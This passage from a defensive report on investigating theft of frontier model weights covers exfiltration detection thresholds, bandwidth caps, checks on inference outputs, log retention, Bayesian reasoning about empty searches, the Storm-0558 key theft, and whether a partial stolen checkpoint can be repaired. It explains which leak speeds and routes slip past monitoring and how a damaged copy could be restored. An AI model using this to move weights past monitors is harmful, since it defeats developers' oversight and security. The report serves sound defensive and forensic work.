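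A checkpoint is much larger than any of these test files. At 122 GB a day, the transfer in the worked case would probably have ranked near the top on this network. Detection would be harder on a training cluster, where many machines may send terabytes. Each theft in the test also lasted only one day. By about the ninth day of a steady theft, more than half of the previous 14 days would include stolen data, so the machine's median would rise to match and its behavior would no longer look like a change. The comparison with other machines might still reveal the theft.

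*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a finer comparison on simulated logs. For each account, it compared the number of rows read from each database table with the number read at the same hour on other days, and it did something similar for network traffic. Matching the hour mattered because nightly backups raised backup traffic to about 30 times its daytime level. The original detection system found none of 39 simulated thefts of this kind, and the hourly comparison found 29. Across all the attacks in the test, the share detected rose from 71 to 80 percent, while false alarms fell from 18.6 to 17.4 a day. For a slow theft, an investigator would also need to add up activity over many hours, since each hour might look normal.

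*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) found that examining DNS lookups over longer periods helped to catch slow leaks hidden in them, such as ten credit card numbers over six hours. It advises accepting a false-positive rate of no more than 0.1 percent, and lowering it until an expert can review every flagged domain.

*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) describes a detector that caught leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, with a 1 percent false-positive rate. At that speed, even the 4-bit copy in the worked case would take about 25,000 years to send. If the developer ran such a detector throughout the window and it flagged nothing, the investigator could probably rule out DNS as the route for a whole checkpoint. These results, for credit card numbers, are little help in the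 harder problem of finding a terabyte in traffic that is already heavy.

### Transfers through approved services

Investigators can calculate a separate floor for each approved provider. Suppose the daily amount varies by 0.1 TB in the earlier example, where a developer sends 40 TB a month to a storage provider. The 30-day floor would then be 0.9 TB, so an extra 8-bit copy would barely stand out and a 4-bit copy might not.

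Flow records can separate theft from ordinary use of a service, but not reliably. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested this on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating. Its best model identified 92.85 percent of the sessions that represented theft but also flagged 12.57 percent of legitimate browsing.

With error rates like these, most alarms would be false. If 10 of 10,000 sessions were thefts, the model would probably flag about 9 of them and about 1,256 innocent sessions. An investigator could use the result to decide which sessions to check first, but would still need the provider's account records.

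### Three speeds of leak

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of transfer: too fast to stop, over days or weeks, and over months or years. Each calls for a different search.

In the paper's example of a fast leak, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the 8-bit copy in the worked case, that is 103 MB per server, which would take about 8 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. Any one server's daily total would look normal, so the investigator should add up traffic from all servers over short intervals. The leak would raise the site's five-minute average by about 27 Gbit/s.

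Daily totals and cumulative-sum tests can detect a transfer that lasts days or weeks, like the one in the worked case. If responders interrupt the transfer, the investigator has to establish how much data had already left.

A leak spread over months or years can still be large enough to detect. Sending the 8-bit copy over a year would take about 2.8 GB a day, and the total would be 16 times the one-year floor for a single machine and destination. The greater difficulty is that the investigator needs a baseline from before the leak began, and those records may have expired.

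### Bandwidth caps as an upper bound

Some developers cap outbound bandwidth. If equipment enforces the cap and the developer logs its settings, multiplying the permitted rate by the elapsed time gives an upper bound on how much data could have left through that equipment. This bound doesn't depend on recognizing suspicious traffic.

A bandwidth cap only limits transfers over the routes it covers, so the investigator has to check for exempt services, private links and physical access to disks. A cap that only triggers an alert doesn't limit how much data can leave. The investigator also has to check whether the cap applies to each machine or to all of them together, because 100 machines limited to 10 Mbit/s each can send 1 Gbit/s in total.

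Temporary exceptions to the cap can raise the bound considerably. In the worked case, a total cap of 10 Mbit/s would set the bound at 6.5 TB. If an engineer had raised the cap to 1 Gbit/s for six hours of maintenance, another 2.7 TB could have left, for a total of about 9.2 TB. Some equipment also permits short bursts above the cap, and the investigator should add those to the total.

Legitimate traffic uses up part of the allowance. If the investigator can account for 5.6 TB of the original 6.5 TB, only 0.9 TB remains, which rules out a whole 8-bit copy unless the intruder compressed it. The 4-bit copy would still fit, and the cap alone would exclude it only if the permitted rate were below about 0.86 Mbit/s for the whole 60 days.

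In May 2025, Anthropic described its own caps as preliminary. It said that introducing them had forced it to understand how data leaves its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Understanding this traffic also lowers the detection floor, because traffic with a known explanation no longer counts toward σ.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the caps among ten notable controls but didn't give the permitted rate. The August edition still lists them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of it. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the caps have exceptions.

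A tight cap isn't practical for inference servers, so Rinberg and colleagues propose limiting how much hidden information the servers' answers can contain. Language models choose words partly at random, but a computer that knows the seed, the number that determines the random draws, can repeat nearly the same choices. A separate server can therefore rerun a sample of answers and check whether the model would have produced the same words. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent.

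By one estimate, checking the servers' answers would increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic from about one day to more than 200. At 5 GB a day, an intruder could take at most 0.3 TB in the 60 days of the worked case, too little for even the 4-bit copy. An investigator could rely on that limit only if the check had covered all the servers' answers throughout that period and the intruder had never controlled the server that ran it.

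## What missing logs and empty searches can show

Investigators can search only the records that still exist. In the worked case, they have good records from September 1 onward, starting with the first known use of the stolen login. But the developer created that login on January 4, and nobody knows when the intruder got it, so the intruder could have taken another checkpoint in the 240 days before September. Investigators search the surviving logs for an earlier theft and find nothing. The value of that result depends on how many of the 240 days the logs cover and how likely the search was to find a theft on those days.

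### How long the main records last

Cloud providers keep some records automatically. Others exist only if the developer turned them on.

| Record | Exists by default? | What sets its lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud management events, such as new accounts and changed settings | Yes | The provider (90 days on AWS), unless the customer saves them for longer |
| Reads of stored objects | No | Mostly the customer's own deletion rules |
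| Cloud flow logs | No | Mostly the customer's own deletion rules |
| Network metrics | Yes | The provider, which usually keeps less detail as readings age |
| Cloud bills | Yes, but often without hourly detail | Accounting rules for the bill; the customer's deletion rules for the detailed report |
| Endpoint records, which list the programs that ran on a machine | Only with a monitoring product | The contract with the product's vendor |

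AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* gives the 90-day limit and describes the event history as a free record that customers can't alter. Each AWS Region has its own event history, so investigators have to check every Region, including those the developer doesn't normally use. To keep events longer, a customer has to create a trail or an event data store, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*.

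In the worked case, the alert came on October 20, when a 90-day record would have reached back to July 22. For each day that responders wait to export the record, they lose its oldest remaining day, so they should suspend automatic deletion immediately, before anyone knows which logs will matter.

Developers have little reason to delete flow records early, because they take up little space. At the ratio of records to traffic that Hofstede and colleagues measured, a site that sends 400 TB in 9 days would produce about 21 GB of unsampled records a day. A year of records would total 7.7 TB, about half the size of one training state.

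### Intrusions that outlast the logs

Dwell time is the number of days from an intruder's first access until the victim discovers it. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations in 2025 by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, so at least half of those intrusions began too early for a 90-day log to still show the first access when they were discovered.

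Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed undetected for even longer, 393 days on average. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) links the campaign to suspected Chinese groups. The victims included law firms and technology companies. In many cases the logs from the time of entry had expired, and investigators couldn't determine how the intruders got in.

The table shows the share of an intrusion that a log would still cover on the day of discovery, calculated as the retention period divided by the dwell time.

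| Dwell time | 30-day log | 90-day log | 180-day log | 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 25% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | 8% | 23% | 46% | 93% |

These dwell times come only from intrusions that somebody found, so they may understate how long a careful thief stays.

Keeping logs longer would have solved only part of the problem in the BRICKSTORM cases. The intruders put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. Organizations often leave appliances out of their inventories and central logs, and many appliances can't run standard monitoring software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that they also tend to have little local storage, so investigators find few traces on them.

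In several cases, the backdoor was gone from the live system and investigators found it only in backup images. Yoder and colleagues also recommend checking a Windows Server log of attempted connections, which often goes back much further than the usual event logs. Investigators of a checkpoint theft should look for similar surviving records, such as old backups of the log server or extracts that an engineer saved while working on another problem.

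### The US government's retention rules

For several years, companies could use the US government's log-retention rules for its own agencies as a benchmark. Under Memorandum M-21-31, issued in 2021, agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. White House budget director Vought (2026) rescinded the memorandum on May 22, 2026, in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, writing that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

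The new minimum is six months of logs that analysts can search immediately and a year of logs they can retrieve with some preparation. The memorandum is inconsistent about the six-month figure. It lists six months among its minimum requirements, but its logging maturity scale requires that much only at the top level. Its deadlines require agencies to reach the level below, which requires three months.

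The rules don't bind private AI developers, but a developer that adopted them could retrieve logs for 93 percent of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. The missing logs would most likely be from the beginning, when the intruder got in.

### The coverage map

Before interpreting an empty search, the investigator needs to know what it covered. A coverage map divides the period into days, the developer's estate into systems, and the ways out into routes. For each combination, the investigator enters one of five marks:

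- **Recorded:** usable records exist for the whole period.
- **Partly recorded:** the records are sampled, have gaps or leave out some kinds of event.
- **Never recorded:** nobody had turned logging on, or the system can't log.
- **Expired:** records existed, but someone or something has deleted them.
- **Possibly altered:** the intruder could have edited or deleted entries.

A simplified map for the worked case might look like this:

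| System and route | Jan 4 to Jun 2 (150 days) | Jun 3 to Aug 31 (90 days) | Sep 1 to Oct 30 (60 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object store, to the internet | Expired | Recorded | Recorded |
| Cluster file system, to the internet | Expired | Partly recorded | Partly recorded |
| Inference servers' disks, to the internet | Expired | Partly recorded | Possibly altered |
| Private circuit to a partner | Never recorded | Never recorded | Never recorded |

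The map should distinguish expired records from ones that never existed, because a backup may still hold the expired ones. It should also list records from different sources separately, because a bill may still cover a route after the flow records for that route have expired.

A suspicious entry in a log the intruder could edit is probably real, since an intruder has little reason to add one except as a decoy. The absence of such an entry is very weak evidence that nothing happened, because the intruder could have deleted it. Mandiant reports that some intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files. It advises setting an alert for any machine that stops sending its logs to the central store.

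A single percentage for log coverage can be misleading. The top level of the federal scale requires the planned logs for at least 95 percent of a system's hardware and software, counting every item equally. A developer could meet that standard with no record of reads from the bucket that holds its checkpoints. Investigators should weight each part of the coverage map by the chance that a thief would have used it.

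### What finding nothing does to the probability of theft

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a theft took place. Let d be the chance that the search would have found a theft if there had been one. If the search never mistakes innocent activity for theft, then after it finds nothing:

probability of theft = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and the search missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there was no theft, in which case the search would certainly find nothing.

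Suppose p is 0.30 in the worked case. Then out of 1,000 developers in the same position, 300 have had an earlier checkpoint stolen and 700 haven't. If the logs cover all 240 days and d is 0.90, the search finds 270 of the thefts and misses 30. Of the 730 developers whose search finds nothing, 30 have had a theft, so an empty search lowers the probability of theft from 0.30 to about 0.04.

But the logs cover only the last 90 of the 240 days. If a theft was equally likely on any day, d, the chance that the search finds a theft that occurred, is 0.90 × 90 ÷ 240, or about 0.34. The search then finds about 101 of the 300 thefts and misses 199. Of the 899 developers who find nothing, 199 have had a theft, so an empty search lowers the probability of theft only to 0.22.

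Searching the same logs more thoroughly would barely lower the probability of theft. Even a perfect search of those 90 days would leave it at 0.21. To get it below 0.05 with a search that finds 90 percent of thefts, the investigator would need logs for at least 234 of the 240 days.

About 94 percent of the remaining probability falls in the 150 days without logs, so the investigator should look for other records from those days. Suppose the developer kept its hourly cloud usage reports for the whole year, and a search of them would find 60 percent of thefts. If that search also finds nothing in those 150 days, d rises to 0.71 and the probability of an earlier theft falls to 0.11.

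The result also depends on the assumption that a theft was equally likely on every day. If a theft was twice as likely on each of the last 90 days as on each of the first 150, perhaps because the intruder probably got the login late, d rises to 0.49 and the result is 0.18. If it was twice as likely on each of the first 150 days instead, d falls to 0.21 and the result is 0.25.

Longer transfers are more likely to overlap the logged period. If a 60-day transfer could have started at any time that let it finish by August 31, there would be about a 50 percent chance that it was running on or after June 3. But the logs might hold only its last few days, which would be harder to recognize.

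The formula doesn't apply to a search that leaves 0.3 TB of traffic unexplained, because that search isn't empty. The investigator has to explain the traffic or weigh it as evidence.

### Where the two numbers come from

The investigator can't estimate p from past cases, because no thefts of frontier weights have been publicly confirmed, but can break it into steps that are easier to judge. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the intruder had the login before September, a 75 percent chance that they would then have found the weights, and an 80 percent chance that they would then have copied them. In that case, p is 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.30.

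Each step should rest on evidence other than the logs being searched, or the same evidence will count twice. Writing p down before the search also helps, because people who know that a search found nothing tend to remember having expected that.

The investigator can build d up from the coverage map:

d = sum over all parts of the map of (share of likely thefts in that part × chance of finding one there)

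In the worked case, suppose that on a day with logs, 90 percent of likely thefts would come from the main object store, where the search would find 96 percent of them. Another 6 percent would come from the partly recorded systems, where it would find 60 percent. The last 4 percent would use the private circuit, where it would find none. Overall, the search would find 0.864 + 0.036 + 0 = 0.90, or 90 percent, of likely thefts. This figure applies to one kind of theft, such as a whole 8-bit copy, and would be lower for a smaller copy or a few shards.

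Test transfers can replace some of these guesses with measurements. A colleague sends dummy files of checkpoint size out of the network over different routes and at different speeds, without telling the searchers when. If the searchers find 18 of 20 transfers, the estimate of d is 0.90, but with so few tests the 95 percent confidence range runs from 0.68 to 0.99. In the worked case with full logs, that range would put the final probability anywhere from 0.5 to 12 percent. Even if they found all 20, the investigator could be 95 percent confident only that d was above 0.86.

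Tests run in November measure the logging in place then, which responders may have improved since the breach. To test a search of older records, the investigator can add artificial thefts to a copy of them, as Marchetti and colleagues did with flow records. Both tests cover only the routes the testers think of. A real thief may have used another, so the true probability of detection, d, is probably somewhat lower than the measured one.

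Combining two searches can also make d look too high. If each would miss 10 percent of thefts and the misses were independent, together they would miss 1 percent. But if half of each search's misses are thefts over a private circuit that neither covers, together they would miss about 5 percent. With p at 0.30, the probability of theft after two empty searches would then be 2.2 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

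### Whether the numbers are too precise

Because p is largely a guess, a result such as 0.22 looks more exact than it is. One way to address this is to repeat the calculation with priors that a skeptic and a pessimist would each accept. The columns use the values of d from the worked case.

| Probability before the search | 90 days of logs (d = 0.34) | Logs plus usage reports (d = 0.71) | Logs for all 240 days (d = 0.90) |
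|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 13% |

The three rows differ too much for anyone to report a single figure with confidence. But in every row, the search of 90 days of logs removes no more than about a third of the original probability, so the search settled little even for people who disagree about p.

The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) avoids p by using likelihood ratios, which don't depend on it. If finding something would favor one of two hypotheses, failing to find it must favor the other, though perhaps only slightly. In the paper's main example, finding a fossil intermediate between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one is weak evidence against a shared ancestor, because so few animals leave fossils that anyone digs up.

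An empty search gives a ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − d) in favor of no theft, where d is the probability that the search would detect a theft if one had occurred. In the worked case, the ratio is 10 to 1 with full logs and 1.5 to 1 with 90 days of logs. With no logs it is 1 to 1, so the search provides no evidence. The investigator can report this ratio and let readers choose p, the prior probability of theft.

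Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone nets fish from a lake and finds that all are more than ten inches long. If the net can't hold anything shorter, the catch doesn't show whether the lake has small fish. Similarly, if site-wide traffic totals normally vary by more than the size of a checkpoint, a search of those totals would probably find nothing whether or not there had been a theft.

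Even without p, the calculation requires d, which can also be a guess. An outsider can check the evidence if the ratio is based on 100 test transfers, but a ratio based on an analyst's impression of the logs mostly reflects the analyst's confidence. The calculation seems most useful inside the investigation, for deciding which records to search next and whether to keep going. Anyone who publishes the result should include the coverage map.

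### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

The best-documented theft that investigators couldn't trace was of a cryptographic key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key to read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, linked the group to the Chinese government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

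The intruders got in by forging login tokens, which mail servers use to identify users. They signed the tokens with a Microsoft key from 2016 that should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too.

Microsoft knew that someone had stolen the key because it could see the thief using it, but it still had to find out how and when the theft happened. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and assigned teams to each.

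In September 2023 the company published an explanation, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It described this sequence of events:

1. In April 2021 a signing system crashed and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory.
2. A software fault left the key in the dump, and Microsoft's checks didn't notice it.
3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network.
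4. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

Microsoft said that because of its retention policies, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration". It still called exfiltration the most probable way the intruders got the key, and said its technical investigation had concluded.

Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realized it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November 2023 but didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024. In the correction, Microsoft says it has not found such a dump, and that the software fault affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained a broader version of the theory, in which key material left the secure environment by mistake and the intruders reached it through the engineer's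 account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft didn't know how or when the key was stolen, and that the company itself had come to consider the crash dump theory no more probable than others. Microsoft told the board that the errors in its post were "not material", and the board disagreed. For more than six months, customers had believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause, although a victim that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't know whether the same route is still open.

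With no logs of the exfiltration, d for that part of the search was close to zero, so Microsoft could learn nothing from finding no trace of the copying. The sequence of events it published was a plausible guess. Its failure to find the dump could count against that theory, but only if dumps from April 2021 were likely to have survived until 2023. Neither Microsoft nor the board says how likely that was. In *Storm-0558 Update*, the security company Wiz similarly concluded that Microsoft could account for only part of the group's activity because of its log retention.

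The gap in the customers' logs had a different cause. Microsoft logged access to individual emails only for customers with a premium license. The State Department had that license, and its analysts discovered the intrusion through an alert they had written for unusual access. The Commerce Department didn't have the license, and although Microsoft turned on the extra logging for it afterwards, it couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. A coverage map would mark the customers' missing records as "never recorded" and Microsoft's as "expired".

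Some dates also changed as more records appeared. Microsoft first gave Commerce June 21 as the date the intruders had accessed its data, but audit logs Microsoft supplied later showed access on June 6. The board also heard that the intrusion may have begun before May 15, the start date Microsoft had published, because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. State reported the intrusion on June 16, so 30-day logs would have begun on May 17, only two days after the published start date.

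Two parts of the investigation came close to the ideal conditions for an empty search. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, imitated the intruders' method of taking email and concluded that the intruders couldn't have used it without creating entries in the premium log. For a mailbox with that log, a thorough search that found no such entries would be strong evidence that nobody had used this method. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, no legitimate system used it, so every attempt to sign with it had to be malicious, and a search for such attempts had no false positives.

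The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. Under that rule, Microsoft would still have had its 2021 access logs when it discovered the theft in June 2023. Developers could apply the same rule to checkpoints, counting the two years from the day they delete the last copy.

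## What part of a checkpoint is worth to a thief

In the worked case, the storage log shows that one role read 198 of the 206 shards. If the other eight never left the developer's systems, the developer needs to know whether the model still works with 96 percent of its shards.

In their analysis of weight theft, Brown and colleagues assume without testing it that a partial copy is "far less valuable" than a full one. Experiments on damaged models suggest that this depends on which parts are missing. Researchers trying to make models smaller ran most of these experiments. They had the complete model and usually removed whatever seemed to matter least. A thief has whatever parts arrived, so the few tests of random or unplanned loss are a better guide.

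### Why value doesn't follow size

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, describe Moonshot's Kimi-K2 as having 1,026 billion parameters and 384 experts per layer for the router to choose from. It picks 8, so each token uses only 32 billion parameters. If E is the number of parameters in those experts and A is the number that every token uses:

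A + E = 1,026 billion

A + E × 8/384 = 32 billion

Solving for E and A gives about 1,015 billion parameters in the experts and 11 billion in the rest of the model. Only that remaining 1 percent is used for every token. It includes the routers, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones. Damage to it affects everything the model does, while losing an expert affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to that expert.

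The amount of data stolen from a training state is also a poor guide to its value. A thief who got only the 2 TB working copy of the weights from the 14 TB training state, or only the 4 TB master copy, could run the model. They could also train it further by starting Adam's averages from zero, as people do when they fine-tune published models. A thief who got only the averages couldn't run the model.

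### Missing layers

Each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives and passes the result on:

output of layer = input + correction

If a layer makes only a small correction to its input, removing it barely changes what the next layer receives. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to find blocks of consecutive layers that a model could do without. They removed up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. Mistral-7B's score collapsed with about 35 percent of its layers removed, and the Qwen models' scores with about 20 percent.

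Those figures include a little retraining, on at most 328 million tokens. When the researchers removed the deepest layers before the final one without retraining, scores fell quickly toward the level of random guessing. Retraining brought them back almost to the level of the carefully chosen blocks. The final layer was usually essential, and scores on grade-school math problems fell as soon as any layers were removed.

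Reasoning at length seems to be the most fragile ability. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. With two or three layers missing, letting the model reason for longer barely helped, and the damaged models tended to repeat themselves. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples improved the scores but left them far below the original model's. Wang and colleagues don't rule out a full recovery through large-scale retraining, but they think it would probably require the original training data.

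*Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained only the output layer and the last few remaining layers. With a quarter of the layers removed and the last two retrained, the model scored 61 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. In a separate test with half the layers removed, it scored 42 percent.

In all of these tests, the researchers chose which layers to remove. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied accidental loss, in which the computers holding a block of layers fail during training. They replaced the missing block with a weighted average of its neighbors and continued training. This worked on models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the method can't replace two neighboring blocks at once, and the first and last blocks needed special preparation before the failure. A thief would also need suitable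 training data. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a trillion-parameter model.

### Missing experts

Lasby and colleagues ranked Kimi-K2's experts by how strongly each affected the output when the router used it, then removed the lowest-ranked half without retraining. The average coding score barely changed, from 63.1 to 62.4 percent. But multiple-choice scores fell from 78.0 to 64.3 percent, and scores on tasks that use software tools over several turns fell from 35.5 to 16.4 percent.

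The result depended mostly on which experts were kept. When Lasby and colleagues kept the most frequently used half instead, the coding score fell to 5.6 percent. In tests on other models, they scored the experts using general web text instead of code, and some of the resulting models couldn't write coherent output. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Alex M., 2026) argues that experts work in combination, so judging them one at a time misses part of the damage from removing them. A method that accounts for pairs did better on average than four others at removing half the experts, in models of up to 122 billion parameters.

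A thief can't run these selection methods on experts missing from the stolen copy. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos et al., 2026) includes random removal for comparison. The table gives the paper's coding scores for models with a quarter of the experts removed from every layer and no retraining. Mixtral was scored on an easier test than the other models.

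| Model | Complete | A quarter removed at random | A quarter removed by their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 67% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59% | 40% | 48% |

GLM-4.5-Air has an extra expert that every token uses, which the researchers left in place. This may be why it did better than the Qwen models. Results also vary from one random draw to the next. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) warns that a single random test can mislead. The scores above are averages over three runs, or five for Mixtral.

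The worked case is missing far less than a quarter of the experts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, tested smaller losses on DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to see whether a cloud service could keep running after a processor failed. They disabled evenly spaced experts and, separately, the experts that each test used most. They also set the router to skip the disabled experts and pick the next best. The averages cover ten tests, mostly multiple-choice.

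| Experts missing | Average, evenly spread | Average, most used | Grade-school math, evenly spread | Grade-school math, most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 1 in 32 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| 1 in 16 | 67.8% | 67.5% | 63.7% | 61.6% |
| 1 in 4 | 64.1% | 62.5% | 53.4% | 31.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 63.1% | 54.2% | 52.3% | 11.1% |

With a quarter of its experts missing, DeepSeek V3 lost about four points on average, while random removal of the same share left two Qwen models unable to solve any coding problems. The models and the pattern of missing experts differ, but the tests probably matter too. One bad token can ruin a program hundreds of tokens long, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one short answer. An investigator who wants to know whether a damaged copy is dangerous should therefore look at long tasks, which Li and colleagues didn't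 test.

A stolen checkpoint that is missing even a few experts can be badly impaired if those experts are important. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a small group of experts in each model that matters far more than the rest. Without them, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produced repetitive text and lost their ability to reason.

### Slices, embeddings, configuration and keys

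Some training software divides every layer among all the processors, so each file holds a slice of every layer. If 8 of 206 such files are missing, every layer lacks 3.9 percent of its numbers. If the missing numbers are typical in size and independent of one another, each layer's calculations would be off by about √0.039, or 20 percent of their normal size, and every layer would pass its errors to the next. This rough estimate suggests that losing slices harms the model more than losing the same number of bytes from a few experts.

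Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their own system. They split some layers that have no experts across four processors. If one slice is lost, they stop using the other three and send the work to a complete copy elsewhere, which a thief with only one copy couldn't do.

The embedding table is small, but the model can't read its input without it. A table for 160,000 tokens, with 7,000 16-bit numbers per token, takes up 2.2 GB, less than half of one shard in the worked case. Blagoev and colleagues keep exact spare copies of the embeddings and the output layer but accept approximate rebuilds of other layers. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some smaller models the embeddings and the output layer share one set of numbers, so a thief with either would have both.

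The configuration file describes the model's structure and takes up only a few kilobytes. In common file formats, the shards also contain the name and dimensions of each block of numbers they hold, so a missing configuration file would probably delay a competent thief but not stop them.

A thief who has encrypted shards but no key can keep them and look for the key later. Even if the developer re-encrypts its own files with a new key, the old key still opens the stolen copy. The investigator therefore needs to find out whether the intruder could have read the old key at any time in the window, and the developer has to protect or destroy every remaining copy of that key.

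### Parts from different training steps

A thief who copied files during training might have some layers from one checkpoint and some from another. Developers have tested such mixtures because saving only part of a model each time takes less storage.

*LLMTailor* combined alternate layers from two successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B and resumed fine-tuning. The finished model scored 72.89 percent on MMLU, against 73.14 percent for an uninterrupted run. The score was 71.64 percent when some of the layers were older. Sun and colleagues interrupted fine-tuning of the same model three times, each time restarting from layers saved at different steps. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was within 0.54 percent of an uninterrupted run. Their software limited the age of each layer to 1,000 steps. *MoC-System* (2024) saved only some experts at each checkpoint and reports no loss of accuracy.

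All of these models had more training on the right data after the mixing, so the results don't show how well a mixture works without it. The fine-tuning runs also changed the weights only slightly between checkpoints. A month of a large training run could change them much more.

In the worked case, the shards of the two 8-bit checkpoints match in size, so an intruder who lacked eight shards of the newer checkpoint could complete the set of files if they had taken the matching eight from September 3. Nobody has measured how well such a mixed model would run, but the investigator should search the logs for reads of those eight older shards.

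### What the thief already has

If the developer fine-tuned a public model, or if the thief stole an earlier version, the thief already has an approximate replacement for every missing part of the checkpoint. Lasby and colleagues compared a pretrained Qwen3-30B with its fine-tuned version and found that fine-tuning moved each expert much less than the typical distance between two experts in the same layer. A missing expert's earlier version is therefore probably a far better substitute than another expert from that layer, although they didn't test this substitution.

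A thief who has the right base model may need only the changes made by fine-tuning. Developers sometimes store these changes as an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the original weights. For a block of 7,000 by 7,000 weights, an adapter of rank 16 (a common size) has 16 × (7,000 + 7,000) = 224,000 numbers, less than 0.5 percent of the block's 49 million. The candidate table should therefore include adapters and name the base model for each. In the worked case, an upper bound of 50 GB on the amount of data taken would rule out the theft of any full copy, but not the theft of an adapter for a model that anyone can download.

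Complete copies can also be much smaller than the ones a developer stores. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported shrinking a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold with a 1.6 percent loss on MMLU, though a 7-billion-parameter model lost more.

A thief who can also query the developer's service could train the damaged copy on its answers, as in distillation. This would probably take fewer queries than training a new model that way, since the stolen weights already contain much of the model's knowledge. But the answers provide less information for the repair than the complete model would. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues repaired their reduced models by adjusting each layer to match the original layer's output, which raised one Mixtral math score from 13 to 28 percent, compared with 48 percent for the complete model. An outside user can't see those internal outputs. After a partial theft,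 the developer should still check for accounts that suddenly start sending large numbers of varied questions.

Computing power limits what a thief can do with any of this. Holding the 1.03 TB copy in memory takes at least 13 processors with 80 GB each. Retraining all of its weights in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including gradients, so it would need about 200 such processors for memory alone. Some thieves could therefore run a copy but not repair it fully. Training only an adapter takes much less memory. Gromov and colleagues did all their repairs, even on the 70-billion-parameter model, on a single processor with 40 GB.

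### Eight missing shards in the worked case

Suppose the developer's model resembles Kimi-K2 and has 60 layers, and the shards follow layer order. Each layer then takes up about 17 GB, so a 5 GB shard holds about 29 percent of a layer.

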